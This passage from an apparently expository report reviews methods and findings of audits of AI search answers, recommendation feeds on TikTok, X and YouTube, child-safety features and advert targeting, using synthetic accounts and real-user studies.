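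Google called the method flawed and the queries "skewed" and unrepresentative of search traffic, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The complaint about the queries isn't very convincing, since they came from a panel recruited to represent US adults. A better objection is that the researchers collected the results pages again in April, so some participants may have seen a different page in March. But random mismatches between the March and April pages would probably have made the two groups look more alike, so they probably didn't cause the gap. The researchers also counted clicks on only the first three cited sources.

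The panel study can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because the questions that trigger overviews may differ from those that don't. Xu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and didn't make users more satisfied.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants. They based the questions on what their audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

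Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. Checking a single answer could take hours. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact or contained opinions added by the assistant. An issue was "significant" if it would materially affect one of these aspects of the answer, for example by misleading the reader about the facts.

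The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. The assistants differed widely:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

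Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with serious factual errors. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to anything, and an answer with no direct sources counted as a significant issue even if its facts were right. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue.

The prompts differed slightly from what an ordinary user would type, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI tools from their sites also lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The anonymous ratings and a second round of checks reduce that concern but don't remove it.

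In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The assistants may have improved, but the questions may also have become easier. The broadcasters had to choose the questions further in advance than the BBC had for the first study, so the questions were less likely to cover fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

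DW, one of the participants, says the broadcasters are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. They don't appear to have published another round, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure that July. By the time the study came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the default ChatGPT model that the journalists tested.

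## Testing a recommendation feed with synthetic accounts

A recommendation feed takes no query, so the auditor has to vary the account instead. To find out what TikTok shows young conservatives, an auditor needs a synthetic account that TikTok treats as a young conservative's, and other accounts that differ from it only in the factor being tested.

### From new accounts to a comparison

The auditor creates matched accounts, trains them, and confirms that the platform has registered the intended interest. The auditor then measures the output without adding new signals and compares it with the output of control accounts. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) describes an April 2025 audit that followed these steps to test whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video.

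The researchers created 25 accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25. They planned to train ten to look left-leaning and ten to look right-leaning, and kept five as controls with no history.

In a pilot, accounts watched many partisan election videos, but their feeds did not become noticeably partisan. The researchers then had each account search for a partisan channel by name and watch ten of its videos. Each account did this for five channels a day over three days. The researchers paired the channels on the two sides by type, such as Kamala Harris with Donald Trump and MSNBC with Newsmax. They also tried to match follower numbers, but some pairs still differed widely. MSNBC had 3.9 million followers and Newsmax about 162,000.

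The next step is to check that the training worked, since a platform may not register what a synthetic account does. The researchers requested each account's next recommendations without playing the videos, because playing them could have changed the feed. They labelled about 60 videos per account by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and those favoring its own side outnumbered those favoring the other. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training.

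Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning. On average, 45% of recommendations to the left-leaning accounts leaned left and 5% leaned right. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% leaned right and 6% leaned left. The researchers dropped the three accounts that failed, so their results apply only to users whose politics TikTok has detected.

The 17 trained accounts and the five controls then opened the same 65 election videos and recorded the first 50 comments in order. The videos came from politically centrist channels. In a sample of 50 comments from each video, at least a quarter leaned left and at least a quarter leaned right. Because every account opened the same videos, the signal sent by opening them is unlikely to have created a difference between the groups.

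For each video, the 22 accounts make 231 pairs, 74 within a group and 157 across groups. The differences within a group serve as the noise floor. The researchers ranked all the pairs from most to least similar and calculated:

R = (average rank of pairs across groups − average rank of pairs within groups) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4)

N is the number of accounts. Suppose there are two left-leaning accounts and two right-leaning ones, which make six pairs. If the two pairs within groups are the most similar, they rank 1 and 2, which average 1.5, and the four pairs across groups rank 3 to 6, which average 4.5. R is then (4.5 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1, the highest possible value. If accounts on opposite sides differ no more than accounts on the same side, R is around 0.

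All the accounts saw nearly the same top ten comments. The average Jaccard coefficient between two accounts was above 0.92 for every video, and R for the choice of comments was close to 0. The order of the comments varied more, with R around 0 for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts' rankings differed most under videos where one side dominated the discussion.

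This made it hard to find out whether TikTok moves up comments that match a user's politics. Of the 14 videos with the strongest reordering, only five had enough comments from both sides to test, all from C-SPAN's channel. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top. The pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent. The researchers rightly call this part exploratory, since they ran 100 tests (ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment), and about five of those would normally look significant by chance.

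### Separating who the user is from what the user does

Yan and Wu's two groups of accounts did different things, so the comparison shows how TikTok responds to behaviour. An auditor may instead want to know whether a platform treats people differently because of their apparent age, gender or location. To isolate that, the accounts have to behave in the same way. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the quantity to measure as:

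Δ = E[Y | signal s₁, policy π] − E[Y | signal s₀, policy π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed. The signal is something the platform can see or infer about the user, such as a stated age. The policy is the rule that determines how the account reacts to each post, and E is the average over many accounts. Suppose an auditor runs 20 accounts with a stated age of 55 (s₁) and 20 with a stated age of 25 (s₀), all under the same policy. If toxic posts make up 6% of the older group's feeds and 4% of the younger group's, Δ is 2 percentage points.

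Accounts with the same policy may take different actions. If the platform shows the older accounts angrier posts, those accounts will have different posts to react to, and their reactions will change their feeds further. Δ includes this knock-on effect.

Older audits often changed a signal, such as stated age, and the account's viewing behavior together. An auditor might have had a "55-year-old" account watch gardening videos and a "25-year-old" account watch gaming videos. If their feeds differed, the cause could have been the stated age, the viewing or both. Audits with real users have the same problem. Such comparisons can show what each kind of user gets, but not how the platform uses the stated age.

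Morosini and colleagues go too far when they say that existing designs fail to separate the two. Hannák and colleagues ran the same search queries from accounts that differed in one feature, such as gender. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of accounts for *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022). The accounts in each pair differed in only one factor, which could be language, location or an action such as liking. Every factor they tested affected the feed, and following a creator had the strongest effect. But the accounts followed simple scripts, so the study couldn't show whether a platform responds differently to the same signal from users with different tastes.

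### What 1,120 accounts saw on X

Morosini and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to give accounts more varied behaviour. They wrote 14 personas, each combining age, gender, race, education and location from US census data with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Populist Right" or "Establishment Liberals". The model read each post with the persona's description and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Its instructions encouraged it to choose an option other than ignoring at least once every five posts.

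The researchers randomly split each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. One group's profiles matched the persona. In each of the other groups, the researchers changed one signal: the birth date, the display name (which suggests a gender) or the location of the IP address. The model's instructions stayed the same, so an account might have an earlier birth date on X but still behave like the original persona.

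The 1,120 accounts ran on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the For You feed and half on the Following feed. X's software selects and ranks the posts in the For You feed, while the Following feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 exposures. Software labelled the posts, and the researchers checked its political and polarisation labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand.

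To compare the two feeds, they calculated:

amplification = (share of For You posts ÷ share of Following posts − 1) × 100%

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
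| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The share of toxic posts grew the most proportionally, from 3.9% to about 5.4%, while the share of political posts rose from 38% to about 43%. The extra toxic posts went to left-leaning accounts. Right-leaning posts increased by similar amounts for left- and right-leaning accounts, so X wasn't simply showing each account more posts that matched its leaning.

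These figures don't show that X's ranking favours the right. The For You feed includes posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, so amplification reflects both the ranking and the wider pool of posts. If popular posts across X leaned right in the weeks after Trump's victory, a ranking that ignored politics could have produced a similar increase. The baseline also depends on whom the accounts followed. GPT-4o chose the first accounts for each persona to follow from X's own suggestions, and real people with the same politics might follow quite different accounts.

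The tests of age, gender and location used the difference between the two feeds' shares of each type of post. Averaged over all 14 personas, changing these signals had little effect. Two of the 18 comparisons (three signals for each of six types of post) reached the usual 5% significance threshold. An older stated age raised the extra share of toxic posts in For You by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the extra share of polarising posts by 1.6 points. About one such result would normally occur by chance, and neither remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

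The results for individual personas varied in both size and direction. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Seven of the comparisons for left-leaning posts were significant, even though none of the three averages for those posts was. The researchers also tested all the personas' effects together and, for each of the six types of post, rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero. Opposite effects may therefore have cancelled out in the averages, and an auditor who looks only at the average could miss discrimination against one kind of user. The researchers can't reliably say which personas X treated differently, because each comparison was between only two groups of 20 accounts. They present this analysis as exploratory.

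### The recommender or the viewer

An auditor who fixes the rule a synthetic account uses to choose videos still can't tell how much of a real person's viewing is due to the recommender and how much to their own taste. Someone who watches a lot of extreme videos may have followed recommendations to them or gone looking for them. To separate the two, the auditor needs to estimate what the same person would have watched if they had chosen differently.

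Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used synthetic accounts to estimate the effect of YouTube's recommendations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For each real person's viewing history, they had several accounts watch the same videos. One account then continued with what the person had actually watched next, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Because the accounts had identical histories until that point, any later difference came from following the recommendations by that rule instead of the person's choices.

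On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched highly partisan material less than the real users had. The gap was widest for users who had watched the most of it. The researchers also had accounts with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. Sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting the partisan history after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. The researchers concluded that, at least since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, what people watch there has mostly reflected their own preferences.

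Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 synthetic accounts on partisan videos and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The recommendations tended to match each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as the researchers followed more of them. A growing share, though never more than 2.5%, came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels. They found no meaningful increase in how ideologically extreme the recommendations were. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) cites this audit alongside another that found YouTube's recommendations could pull users away from extreme content.

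Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose that highly partisan videos make up 40% of what someone chooses to watch. A synthetic account that copies their history and then follows the recommendations gets 25%, while a new account with no history gets 5%. The recommender has a moderating effect compared with the person's own choices, even though it gives the synthetic account five times the share of partisan videos that it gives a new account.

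Audits also differ in the watch histories they give their accounts. An account trained only on partisan videos gives YouTube a much stronger signal than most people do, since real histories usually include music, sport and cookery too. The measured outcomes differ as well. An audit may measure the average lean of all recommendations or the share that comes from a few alarming channels, and that share can rise slightly without visibly changing the average.

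A person's real watch history already includes videos that YouTube recommended, so an account that replays it doesn't show what the person would watch without a recommender. Comparing the account with the person shows what happens when a simple rule takes over choosing among the recommendations. It can't rule out that earlier recommendations helped form the person's taste.

Drift can also depend on the subject. Yan and Wu cite a TikTok audit in which the feed increasingly recommended similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty, but showed no sign of leading accounts interested in war or mental health towards extreme material.

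### Losing a language on YouTube

The language of recommended videos, like their politics, can change as a user follows recommendations. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested whether YouTube was teaching children in Kyrgyzstan to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz, as parents there feared. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital, 70 of the 74 videos that researchers saw children watching were in Russian.

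The researchers created four personas, a child and an adult for each of two languages, Kyrgyz and Russian. Each synthetic account watched ten videos that suited its persona. It then took eight browsing steps, either choosing a recommendation or returning to the homepage each time, and recorded the top six recommendations. The researchers analysed between 41 and 47 runs for each persona. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages by hand, because the available software couldn't transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

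The accounts that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations throughout, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. The accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also began with mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. These accounts ended up with a smaller share of Kyrgyz videos than brand-new accounts got.

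These accounts browsed at random, and each stray click gave YouTube a new signal, whereas a child who wanted Kyrgyz videos would keep choosing them. That may explain some of the drift, but the Kyrgyz adult accounts browsed in the same way and their feeds stayed in Kyrgyz. Just two channels offered more than 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz, so a total lack of material doesn't explain the drift either. But there may be far more children's videos, or more popular ones, in English and Russian.

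The result only partly confirms the parents' fear, because the feeds drifted mainly towards English and wordless videos, not Russian. The evidence on Russian is stronger in the researchers' search tests, where words spelled the same in Russian and Kyrgyz, such as "TikTok", returned far more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones.

The researchers also tested what happens when a parent and child share a device. An account watched ten adult videos, paused for five minutes, and then watched ten children's videos. If the adult videos were in Kyrgyz, the account got more Kyrgyz recommendations than a child's own device did, even when the children's videos were in Russian. Families could try sharing a device this way, though the recommendations also reflected the parent's interests, and many were films rather than cartoons.

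### Signals from outside the platform

YouTube's owner, Google, can also learn about people from other websites, many of which use its analytics or advertising software. Chouaki and colleagues tested whether this affects YouTube's recommendations. Their synthetic accounts were fresh browsers that weren't signed in to Google. Each browser first played one sports video so that YouTube would start making recommendations, then opened 20 news articles a day for five days. The researchers collected the recommendations on YouTube's homepage each day. Some of the browsers were Chrome with its default settings, which allow this tracking, and others were Brave, which blocks it.

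The researchers have published only preliminary results, from 100 accounts. They scored how similar in meaning the text of each recommended video was to false claims collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. After the news reading, the average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome and didn't rise in Brave.

This result is weak evidence that tracking spreads misinformation. The increase is tiny, and the researchers don't report a margin of error. A video that debunks a false claim, or an ordinary news report on the same subject, may also score as similar to the claim. But the possibility matters for other audits, because if accounts visit different websites before the test, their feeds might differ for reasons unrelated to what they watched.

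### Testing the "Not Interested" button

A user who doesn't like their feed can skip videos or press a button to say they aren't interested. To measure how these actions change the feed, an auditor needs accounts with the same viewing history that then behave differently. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to copy one TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts without having those accounts watch the videos. To check that it worked, they copied the history of an account that had watched cooking videos to four new accounts. All five accounts then got similar shares of cooking videos, well above those of accounts with no history.

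The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The researchers then made four copies of each account. For the next 200 videos, two copies skipped everything, while the other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". For the last 200, one copy from each pair continued as before and the other went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each topic.

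Training was fast. Of the first 200 videos, 44.5% were on topic for accounts trained on cooking, 44.5% for those trained on sports betting, and 38% for those trained on fitness. For accounts that skipped every video from the start, 8.5% were about cooking, 1.5% about sports betting, and 1.5% about fitness.

Both ways of showing disinterest worked. In a preliminary test on cooking, accounts that kept watching the topic got it in 30.5% of their videos. Skipping reduced this to 16%, and pressing the button reduced it to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history. In the main experiment, the button beat skipping in most runs. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that returned to the topic got significantly more of it than the copy that carried on showing disinterest:

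| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Each test for relapse compared two accounts and counted videos rather than accounts, so some of the relapses may be chance differences between the two accounts. The overall pattern of 11 relapses after skipping and five after using the button is more convincing than any single run.

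A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. The result is more worrying for someone who is trying to stop gambling and gives in once. The button is also easy to miss, because TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

An earlier study of YouTube by the Mozilla Foundation, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), was much less encouraging. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and sent YouTube one kind of feedback when they rejected a video. Compared with a control group whose rejections sent no feedback, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

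The two studies covered different platforms in different years, and they defined unwanted recommendations differently. Mozilla looked for recommendations that resembled a video the person had rejected, while Kaplan and colleagues counted everything on a broad topic. Their accounts also pressed the button every time they detected a video on that topic, which few people would do. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their results don't contradict users who say the button does little for them, since a measurable effect may still be smaller than people expect.

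### Testing child-safety features

A safety feature is easier to test than a feed, because the company has usually said what the feature should do. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested 86 such features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for their report *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*, they worked from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, a non-profit, and created test accounts posing as children and as adults.

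In their summary for the Social Science Research Council, the researchers write that to pass, a feature had to work as described and a child had to be realistically able to use it. By this standard, 51 of the 86 failed. Horváth (2026) reports in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten* that 34 of these didn't protect the user adequately, nine couldn't be made to work at all, and eight were too deep in the settings. Tools against bullying and compulsive use did worst.

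Egypt Independent gives failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. These rates don't rank the platforms by safety, and Horváth notes that the researchers don't claim they do. Snapchat had only 11 features to test, while Instagram had 29, and each rate counts a minor setting the same as a block on messages from strangers. The researchers also left out the tools that parents control from their own accounts. The companies dispute several of the findings.

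Individual failures can be more informative than the totals. TikTok is supposed to stop minors from searching for material about self-harm and eating disorders. Northeastern University reports that TikTok began suggesting such material to an account registered to a minor. One well-documented case like this shows that the block can fail, though not how often it does.

### Synthetic accounts and real people

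The main objection to these audits is that scripted accounts don't behave like people. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts only watched, skipped and pressed one button, and they had a single interest that never changed. Real users also like, share and comment, and they may tire of cooking videos because they've discovered gardening. If a feed adapts to all of this, results from a script may not apply to any real user.

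The artificial behaviour of synthetic accounts hardly affects a test of a safety feature. If a child's account can reach material that the company says it blocks, the block has failed, however the account otherwise behaves. But artificial behaviour is a serious problem for estimates of what people typically see. When Haroon and colleagues' most partisan accounts get a certain share of conspiracy videos, nobody can infer how many real viewers get the same share without knowing how many behave like those accounts.

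Claims about cause and effect fall in between. Morosini and colleagues argue that their accounts needn't imitate people accurately, as long as they behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation and behave the same way in every group. Any constant bias in GPT-4o's choices then cancels out when they subtract one group's result from another's. That argument is sound up to a point, but they also found that X's response to a signal such as age seems to depend on the persona. If so, an effect measured on accounts that behave unrealistically may be correct for those accounts but wrong for real users of that age. Their comparison of the two feeds is even more vulnerable to unrealistic behaviour, because GPT-4o's choices shaped both feeds.

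Using a language model makes the accounts' behaviour more varied, but not necessarily more human. GPT-4o processed every post in full, including those it did not react to, whereas people scroll past much of their feed. The instruction to react at least once every five posts may also have made some accounts more active than real people matching their personas would be. All the accounts were new, and a platform may rely more on a stated age or location when an account has little history.

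Replaying real histories answers part of the objection, because the viewing up to the split is genuine, but after that the account follows a fixed rule again. The method also needs people who will share their histories, and it can't easily reproduce years of use or activity on other sites.

An auditor can find out how much the script matters by running the same comparison under several kinds of behaviour. For the self-harm audit, some accounts might linger on every sad video, some on half of them, and some on a mix of sad videos and football. If the share of self-harm videos rises in every case, the finding doesn't depend on one artificial routine. If it rises only for accounts that linger on every sad video, the auditor has found a risk for users who behave like that, and needs data from real people to learn how many do. The auditor also needs to repeat the comparison later, because platforms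 change their recommenders and attempts to repeat earlier TikTok audits have sometimes failed.

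## Auditing with real users

An auditor needs real users to learn how many people behave like a synthetic account, or how a feed affects people. Real users' records are far more sensitive than a synthetic account's, because a month of searches can reveal an illness, a debt or a pregnancy.

### Five ways to involve people

| Method | What participants do | What the auditor must protect | Who is missing |
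|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Give the auditor a copy of their platform records | Years of history, including messages from other people | People who can't manage the download or won't share the file |
| Logging extension | Install browser software that records what pages show and what they click | Anything private that appears in the browser | People who only use a phone |
| Altering extension | Install software that also changes what pages show | The same records, and the participants' own welfare | Phone-only users, and those who drop out midway |
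| Reports of bad experiences | Press a button or fill in a form when something bothers them | The identity of the person and the details of the incident | People who didn't notice a problem or didn't bother to report it |
| Workshop | Examine a system together for a few hours | What participants say in front of each other | People who live elsewhere or can't spare the time |

In a data donation, the participant requests their records from the platform, which EU privacy law entitles them to, and gives the file to the auditor. The auditor can supply a program that runs on the participant's computer and extracts only the fields the audit needs, so private messages never leave the computer. Donated records can cover phone use and the years before the audit began, which a browser extension can't. But the platform decides what goes into the file. A watch history usually lists the videos someone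 played but not the recommendations they ignored, so it is poor evidence of what the platform showed them.

An extension can record everything on a page, so the consent form should specify which sites it covers, what it saves, who will see the data and when the auditor will delete it. Lam and colleagues also let participants review everything the software had collected and delete any of it. About a quarter deleted something, typically nine adverts. Deletions protect participants but can bias an audit, because someone is more likely to remove an advert for debt advice than one for shoes. The researchers therefore counted the deletions but did not keep the deleted items.

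A participant can't consent on behalf of friends whose posts appear in their feed, so the auditor should discard names and private posts unless the audit question requires them.

The lack of phone data is the most serious gap in extension studies. Lam and colleagues cite an estimate that 15% of American adults go online only by smartphone, and many people who own a computer still do most of their scrolling on a phone.

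### What people see and what they choose

A logging extension can record both the links on a page and the ones the user clicks. Robertson and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, they recorded participants' Google results, the results they clicked and the other sites they visited. News that matched participants' politics made up a larger share of what they chose to read than of what Google showed them, and so did news from unreliable sites. The researchers concluded that users' choices mattered more than Google's ranking.

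Suppose Google shows someone 1,000 news links in a month, 100 of them from partisan sites. The person clicks on 50 links, 10 of them partisan. Partisan sites make up 10% of the links shown and 20% of the links clicked, so an auditor who saw only the clicks would overestimate the partisan share of what Google showed by a factor of two.

The gap between the two figures doesn't entirely rule out the ranking as a cause. If 20% of the top links were partisan, someone who always clicked on the first result without looking at the source would produce the same numbers. The auditor should therefore also compare the clicks with exposure weighted by position.

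An auditor who wants to know whether a feed serves its users has to ask them as well as log what they do, because people don't always want the items they click on. Milli and colleagues (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025) asked Twitter users about tweets from two versions of their timeline, one ranked by engagement and one in reverse chronological order. Users only slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based timeline, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

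### The study behind the "ragebait" headlines

Gault reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (August 2026) that X was driving engagement by making users fight in the replies. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) gave a similar account. The original paper is *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

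The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, although Stanford's article describes the participants as randomly selected. Participants filled in a survey about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. A language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then looked at which posts from followed accounts X was more likely to promote into For You. Because they considered only followed accounts, the wider pool of posts on X couldn't distort the comparison, as it could in the audit by Morosini and colleagues.

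They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.30 between participants' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed. It was −0.15 overall between participants' own values and those that X amplified, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, the latter correlation was slightly positive for Republicans. X tended to promote posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and to demote those that expressed caring.

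The paper found a mismatch, and a larger one for Democrats, but the evidence that angry replies cause it is much weaker. According to Stanford's article, users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, however, both parties' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Only Democrats' replies had a negative correlation, and it was slight (−0.07). The engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies.

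A few replies could still matter, because code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues hypothesise that Democrats reply to posts they object to and that X then shows them more such posts, but say this still needs testing. X might instead favour certain topics, such as crime, that happen to involve security and rules.

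### Swapping adverts between strangers

To find out how people respond to a different selection, an auditor has to change what they see. Lam and colleagues did this with online adverts in their sociotechnical audit.

The researchers advertised a one-minute screening survey on a site where people take part in research for money. Of the 5,600 people who completed it, 1,310 signed up for the audit. The researchers offered places to 600 of them, balanced by race and gender. Of these, 402 completed the set-up and 244 completed the whole study. Participants received $10 for setting up the software and $10 for each of two surveys.

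In the first week, the algorithm audit, a browser extension recorded every advert it detected, whether it appeared on screen, and whether the participant clicked on it. In the second week, the user audit, the researchers paired participants at random, and the extension replaced each person's adverts with ones that advertisers had targeted at their partner. The replacements were real adverts that had reached a real person, so the main difference was how well they matched the person seeing them.

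At the end of each week, participants looked at a collage of up to 40 adverts from that week. They rated how interested they were and how well the adverts represented them, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They then rated up to 24 adverts one at a time and marked which ones they remembered. This second set included some adverts that had never appeared on their screen, to catch false memories.

| Measure | Own adverts, week 1 | Partner's adverts, week 2 |
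|---|---|---|
| Interest, collage | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling represented, collage | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Interest, single adverts | 3.72 | 2.93 |
| Feeling represented, single adverts | 3.90 | 3.14 |
| Correctly recognised | 40.9% | 43.0% |

Targeting clearly made adverts more appealing, but people still rated the adverts targeted at them only about neutral. Recognition of single adverts didn't change significantly, although participants thought they recognised less of the collage in the second week. The rate at which they claimed to remember adverts they hadn't seen rose from 20.8% to 27.4%. Some of those adverts were originally meant for them and may have looked familiar.

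Across both weeks, participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 adverts (0.04%), which is too few to tell whether the swap affected clicks.

People seemed to get used to their partner's adverts. Between the two surveys, their interest in those adverts rose by 17% and their feeling of being represented by them by 18%, while ratings of their own adverts barely changed. Lam and colleagues infer that much of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from repetition, which would weaken the case for collecting so much personal data.

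That inference needs a better test, because every pair swapped adverts and no group kept its own for both weeks. The rise could therefore have come from answering the same questions twice. Of the 319 people who completed the first survey, 75 didn't complete the second, and those who most disliked the new adverts may have been among them. Using a statistical model, the researchers also found no significant overall change in interest or representation between the two weeks.

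The swap seemed to affect some groups more than others. Interest fell by 1.34 points among women and 0.93 among men, and by 1.50 among Black participants and 1.06 among white participants. But there were only 30 Black participants, and their interest in their adverts started higher (5.00, compared with 3.70 for white participants), so it had further to fall.

The extension also missed some adverts, typically catching about 80% of them in a check of 150 pages. Participants' phones presumably kept showing their usual adverts. Both gaps probably made the two weeks more alike than they would have been if every advert had been swapped.

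### The same design for search and feeds

Swapping search results between two people wouldn't work, because they type different queries. An auditor could instead replace a person's results with those that a fresh browser gets for the same query:

1. In the first week, record each participant's queries, results and clicks. At the same moment, send each query from two fresh browsers.
2. Compare the participant's results with a fresh browser's, using the difference between the two fresh browsers as the noise floor. This shows how much the engine personalises.
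3. In the second week, randomly choose half the participants and show them the fresh browser's results. The other half keep their own.
4. Compare how often each half clicks, rewords a query, or reports finding what they needed.

The half of participants who keep their own results are the control group that the advert study lacked. Sending participants' queries from other browsers discloses the queries to the search engine a second time, so the consent form has to cover this. The software should leave medical and crisis searches alone, because someone looking for help with an overdose needs the engine's normal page.

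For a feed, the auditor could swap public posts between paired users, but not posts from private accounts. Reordering each person's own feed avoids most of that problem. Either way, the platform will learn from what people do with the altered feed, which may change the posts it selects during the experiment. The software should therefore save the original feed too, as Lam and colleagues saved the adverts they replaced.

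Participants have to know that the software may change what they see, but knowing exactly how could affect their answers. The auditor can tell them that changes are possible and explain the details afterwards.

### Re-ranking a live feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's X feeds without X's help. When a participant opened For You in a browser, an extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post on eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and marked posts that expressed at least four. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

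The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024. In one, the software moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with unaltered feeds. The first three days served as a baseline, and the changes lasted for the next seven. Northeastern University quotes one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, as saying that concerns about censorship were the reason they didn't remove any posts.

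Of the 1,662 people who qualified, 1,256 finished. They rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Effect compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
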